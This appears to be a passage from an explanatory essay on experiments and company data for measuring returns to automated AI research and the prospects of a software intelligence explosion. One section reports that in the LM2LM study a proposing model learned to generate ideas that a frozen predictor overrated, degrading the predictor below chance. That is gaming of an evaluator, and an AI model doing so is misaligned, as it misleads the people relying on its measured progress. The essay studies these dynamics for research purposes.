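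The result for eight agents doesn't affect this conclusion, because the last run measures the feedback directly. But it matters if better software makes the same researchers cheaper to run and developers spend the savings on more of them. Doubling software quality would then double the number of agents, and the pace would be 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 times what it was before. Progress would still slow, but each doubling would take only 11 per cent longer than the last.

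### Combining the changes

A factorial design runs every combination of the changes. If the idea production function is right, their effects multiply, and the example predicts these times in hours:

| Researcher agents | Original code | Code twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Four original agents | 30 | 50 |
| Eight original agents | 20 | 33 |
| Four new agents | 25 | 42 |
| Eight new agents | 17 | 28 |

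The extra combinations test whether the equation holds. For example, suppose eight original agents took 45 hours on the faster code instead of 33. That would mean extra agents help less on harder problems, so a single value of λ would not describe both cases.

The design also uses runs efficiently, since each one contributes to the estimates of all three parameters, but it still needs many of them. If identical runs differ in length by about 30 per cent, three runs of each combination, 24 in total, would give λ and β standard errors of about 0.18 each. The ratio λ/β would have a standard error of about 0.3, twice that of the Stockfish estimate.

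An experimenter who only wants to know whether progress accelerates can get a clearer answer from the same number of runs by using twelve to test the original agents with the original code and twelve to test the new agents with the faster code. In the example, the 95 per cent interval for the second group's relative pace would run from about 0.57 to 0.92, which excludes acceleration because it is entirely below 1. With three runs in each group, as in the ignition test of AIDE², the interval would run from 0.45 to 1.16, which does not exclude it.

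### Changing the experiment compute

In the first set of runs, all the agents share the same chips for testing their ideas, so λ applies only to labour. A second set of runs would give the agents twice as many chips.

Suppose doubling the chips alone raises the pace 1.4-fold. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, doubling both agents and chips should raise it 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1-fold. A larger increase would mean that agents and chips are stronger complements than the formula assumes, so a takeoff on fixed hardware would hit a bottleneck sooner. A smaller increase would mean they substitute for each other more easily.

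According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu studied this relationship in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. An experimenter can instead change the two inputs directly.

Comparing four agents with eight might still not reveal the bottleneck. Under the more general formula with ρ = −0.2, if labour and compute matter equally at the start, the first doubling of labour raises research input by 40 per cent and the sixth by 25 per cent. An experimenter would have trouble distinguishing 40 per cent from the 41 per cent expected under Cobb-Douglas, but could detect the later decline by comparing, for example, 1, 8 and 64 agents on the same chips.

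### Where the better code and the new researcher come from

The estimate of β depends on who wrote the faster starting code. If the same researcher agents wrote it in an earlier run, they have already used the ideas that come to them most easily. If people wrote it, some of those ideas may still be available, and β will look smaller. Agent-written code is the better choice because a takeoff model describes software that automated researchers have improved themselves. The experimenters should also use several versions of the starting code, since versions that run equally fast can leave different improvements to find.

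Building the new researcher is harder. Code that trains a very small language model can't produce a model able to do research. A company could train two full-sized models with the same amount of compute, one with the old training code and one with the new, and use both as researchers. This would measure θλ properly, but training two models of that size would be expensive.

A cheaper option is to have the agents speed up the software that runs their own language model. When this software becomes twice as fast, the same budget pays for twice as many agents, without any training. The feedback then equals λ if running the model accounts for nearly all of the agents' cost. But this version measures returns only for the efficiency of running models, not for improvements in what they can do.

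### What existing testbeds can measure

Three kinds of existing experiment come close to parts of this design.

| | *CoEvoBench* | Training speed records | LM2LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Benchmark score | Speed-up | Reduction in prediction error |
| Number of researcher agents | Could vary | Could vary | One model makes separate proposals |
| Better starting software | A system from an earlier run | The code behind an earlier record | A better training recipe |
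| Researcher built with the improved software | No | No | No |
| Experiment compute | Four GPUs for up to 24 hours | The experimenter's choice | A set number of training runs |

*CoEvoBench* is closer to real AI development than runs that change only a scaffold. Its 75 main runs needed at most 7,200 GPU-hours, so repeating them with eight GPUs or several researcher agents is feasible. Experimenters could estimate β by starting new runs from systems that earlier runs produced.

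Those systems would have to stay intact, because weights and scaffold depend on each other. In 35 systems with newly trained weights, the average score fell from 19.8 to 2.6 per cent when the experimenters replaced the researcher's scaffold with an established one. The established scaffold raised the standard instruction-trained model's score from 30.2 to 37.8 per cent, so the newly trained weights had adapted to the researcher's scaffold.

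The same problem can arise within a run. In one of GPT-6 Astra's runs on everyday apps, new weights at first solved five more tasks than the original weights. After a change to the scaffold, they solved four fewer, and the researcher had to train again to regain a lead of four. An estimate of β would include the effort spent restoring earlier gains, which is right if full-scale AI development also involves such effort.

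The main drawbacks of *CoEvoBench* are its bounded scores and its small target models, which are too weak to take over as researchers.

Speed records for training language models have a much better unit. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 9.5 doublings, slightly more than the nine doublings in the 17-month forecast, so the task has left room for large improvements. Where the record holders publish their code, each record also provides a starting point of known speed.

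A researcher agent that starts from an old record may reproduce later published improvements from its language model's training data rather than discover them. Its progress would then be fast up to the latest record in that data and slow afterwards, so the experiment would overestimate β. Experimenters could reduce this effect by starting every run from code newer than the training data and blocking internet access.

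Returns estimated from small models may also be wrong for large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. If the same research produced both improvements, then r, calculated as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, would be about 2.3 times as high at the frontier as at small scale.

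### Predicting results instead of testing

Training a new model to test every idea is expensive, so experimenters may be tempted to replace some tests with predictions. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3.8-27B to propose better ways of training small models. Their method, LM2LM, rewards the model for good proposals. They calculate that testing 25,600 proposals, a plausible number for this kind of training, would take over a million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

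They therefore had a second language model, with frozen weights, predict how much each proposal would help, based on the results of 100 real training runs. At three points they tested some of the proposals it rated highest and added the results to its evidence, bringing the total to 200 real runs. Generating all this data cost about $40,000.

The final proposals did well in real tests on new tasks. They reduced the prediction error of ordinary language models by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.0065 for proposals from the stronger GPT-6 Sol. Before training, Qwen's proposals had made the models worse on average.

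But the predictions became misleading when Lin and colleagues did not update the predictor with new results. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful of two proposals for the same task fell from 72 per cent early in training to 37 per cent at the end, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The proposing model had learned to produce ideas that the predictor overrated. With regular updates, accuracy was still 61 per cent at the end.

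An experiment on returns to research has to measure output with real training runs rather than predicted gains, because a predictor that becomes less accurate over time could make progress look steady after it had stopped. Researcher agents can still use predictions to decide what to test.

LM2LM also provides some evidence on compute bottlenecks. Lin and colleagues tested a version that made the same number of real runs but randomly chose which new proposals to test. Its average gain was 0.011, compared with 0.017 without this change. Better choices therefore produced a larger gain from the same experiment compute, although the method still depended on real results.

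LM2LM doesn't measure the returns. Estimating them would first require converting reductions in prediction error into savings in training compute. The improved small models were never used as researchers, and the tests covered single proposals rather than long research projects. Its costs are still useful for planning. A real training run cost about $200, so 24 research runs with 50 training runs each would cost around $240,000, plus the cost of running the researcher agents.

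### Testing at larger scales

Ho and Whitfill's proposals address the question of scale more directly. Randomly assigning compute budgets would show how much experiment compute limits research. It would not show whether the discoveries work in larger models, but testing small-scale algorithms in large training runs would. If the results of small experiments predict those of large ones well, automated researchers could make progress at the frontier without running ever-larger experiments.

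An extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues shows what is at stake. Suppose that an AI system's capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T. After that, they achieve nothing until developers get more compute. On fixed hardware, an experiment that stopped before this point could find a high r just before progress came to a halt.

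Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less discouraging reason why past innovations worked best at large scale. Developers expected to have more compute each year, so they may have looked for algorithms that would benefit from it. With fixed hardware, they might look for different algorithms. Experimenters could check this by asking one group of agents to improve a small training run and another to improve a large one, then testing each group's discoveries at both sizes.

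Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how much software progress came from better training data. If most of it did, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely. Existing studies analyse published results, for which researchers chose the algorithms and the data together. An experimenter could help separate their effects by training old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data.

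Ho and Whitfill don't expect such experiments to settle the debate. Few organisations could afford the tests at frontier scale, and better data won't help much if the equation is wrong. The factorial design can reveal some errors in the equation, but only within the range it covers.

### Why not study the hard tasks instead?

One objection to this approach is that we could learn more by studying which research tasks are hard to automate. An AI system might need too many examples to learn a task, fail in unfamiliar situations, or be unable to keep learning on the job. If a tenth of research still took people as long as before, research as a whole could never go more than ten times as fast, whatever the values of λ and β.

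Speed-up tasks are a poor guide to such obstacles because they suit AI systems unusually well. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Research in the proposed experiment could therefore progress much faster than AI research as a whole.

But even with a complete list of the hard tasks, we could predict only when AI systems could do all the research, not what would happen next. I. J. Good, the mathematician who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. An explosion may also be possible while some hard tasks remain. Chan and colleagues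 cite a model of software and hardware research in which fast enough automation overcomes the bottlenecks from such tasks, though they add that we have no data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they will matter.

The same experiment could address both questions. Experimenters could let human researchers take over whenever the agents got stuck, and record what the researchers did and how long it took. Comparing these runs with fully automated ones would show how much each kind of task slowed progress.

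### Data that only AI companies have

Companies could supply much of the missing evidence from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues list figures they think companies could safely publish. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to send standard reports to public authorities and independent auditors. The two proposals cover some of the same items, and most items are relevant to a particular part of the calculation.

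| Data | Who asks for it | What it would inform |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Cunningham and colleagues | Growth of software efficiency, and so r |
| Pace of improvement in algorithms | Chan and colleagues | Growth of software efficiency, and so r |
| Staff by seniority and by type of work | Cunningham and colleagues | Growth of human research labour, and so r |
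| Research spending on people, experiment compute and AI researchers | Both | Growth of total research effort, and so r; also θ |
| Total research spending, with an index of prices | Cunningham and colleagues | Growth of total research effort, and so r |
| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Cunningham and colleagues | How much capabilities respond to efficiency, a part of θ |
| Randomized trials of how more capable AI affects research productivity | Cunningham and colleagues | How much research effort responds to capabilities, the other part of θ |
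| Share of research contributions that AI systems produce | Chan and colleagues | The extent of automation, and so whether E = kA applies yet |
| Delays due to compute, data, hard tasks and long training runs | Chan and colleagues | Limits that the basic equation omits |

Most of these figures would improve the historical estimate of r rather than measure λ and β separately. They would also come from companies that choose their own budgets, often in response to promising results. To avoid this problem, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies assign random amounts of labour and experiment compute to research teams. Since this is expensive, they also suggest using AI researchers in place of human teams.

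Their easiest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with double the researchers, double the compute, and double both, the same comparisons as in the factorial experiment. If managers expected 30 per cent more progress from the researchers, 50 per cent from the compute and 120 per cent from both, their answers would suggest that researchers and compute are strong complements, because multiplying the separate effects (1.3 × 1.5) gives a gain of only 95 per cent. These answers are opinions, but a company could collect them in a day.

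In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham say that AI companies released a lot of useful data over six months in 2026, but could release much more. The largest gap in the data is spending on AI researchers, which affects both the growth of research effort and the strength of the feedback.
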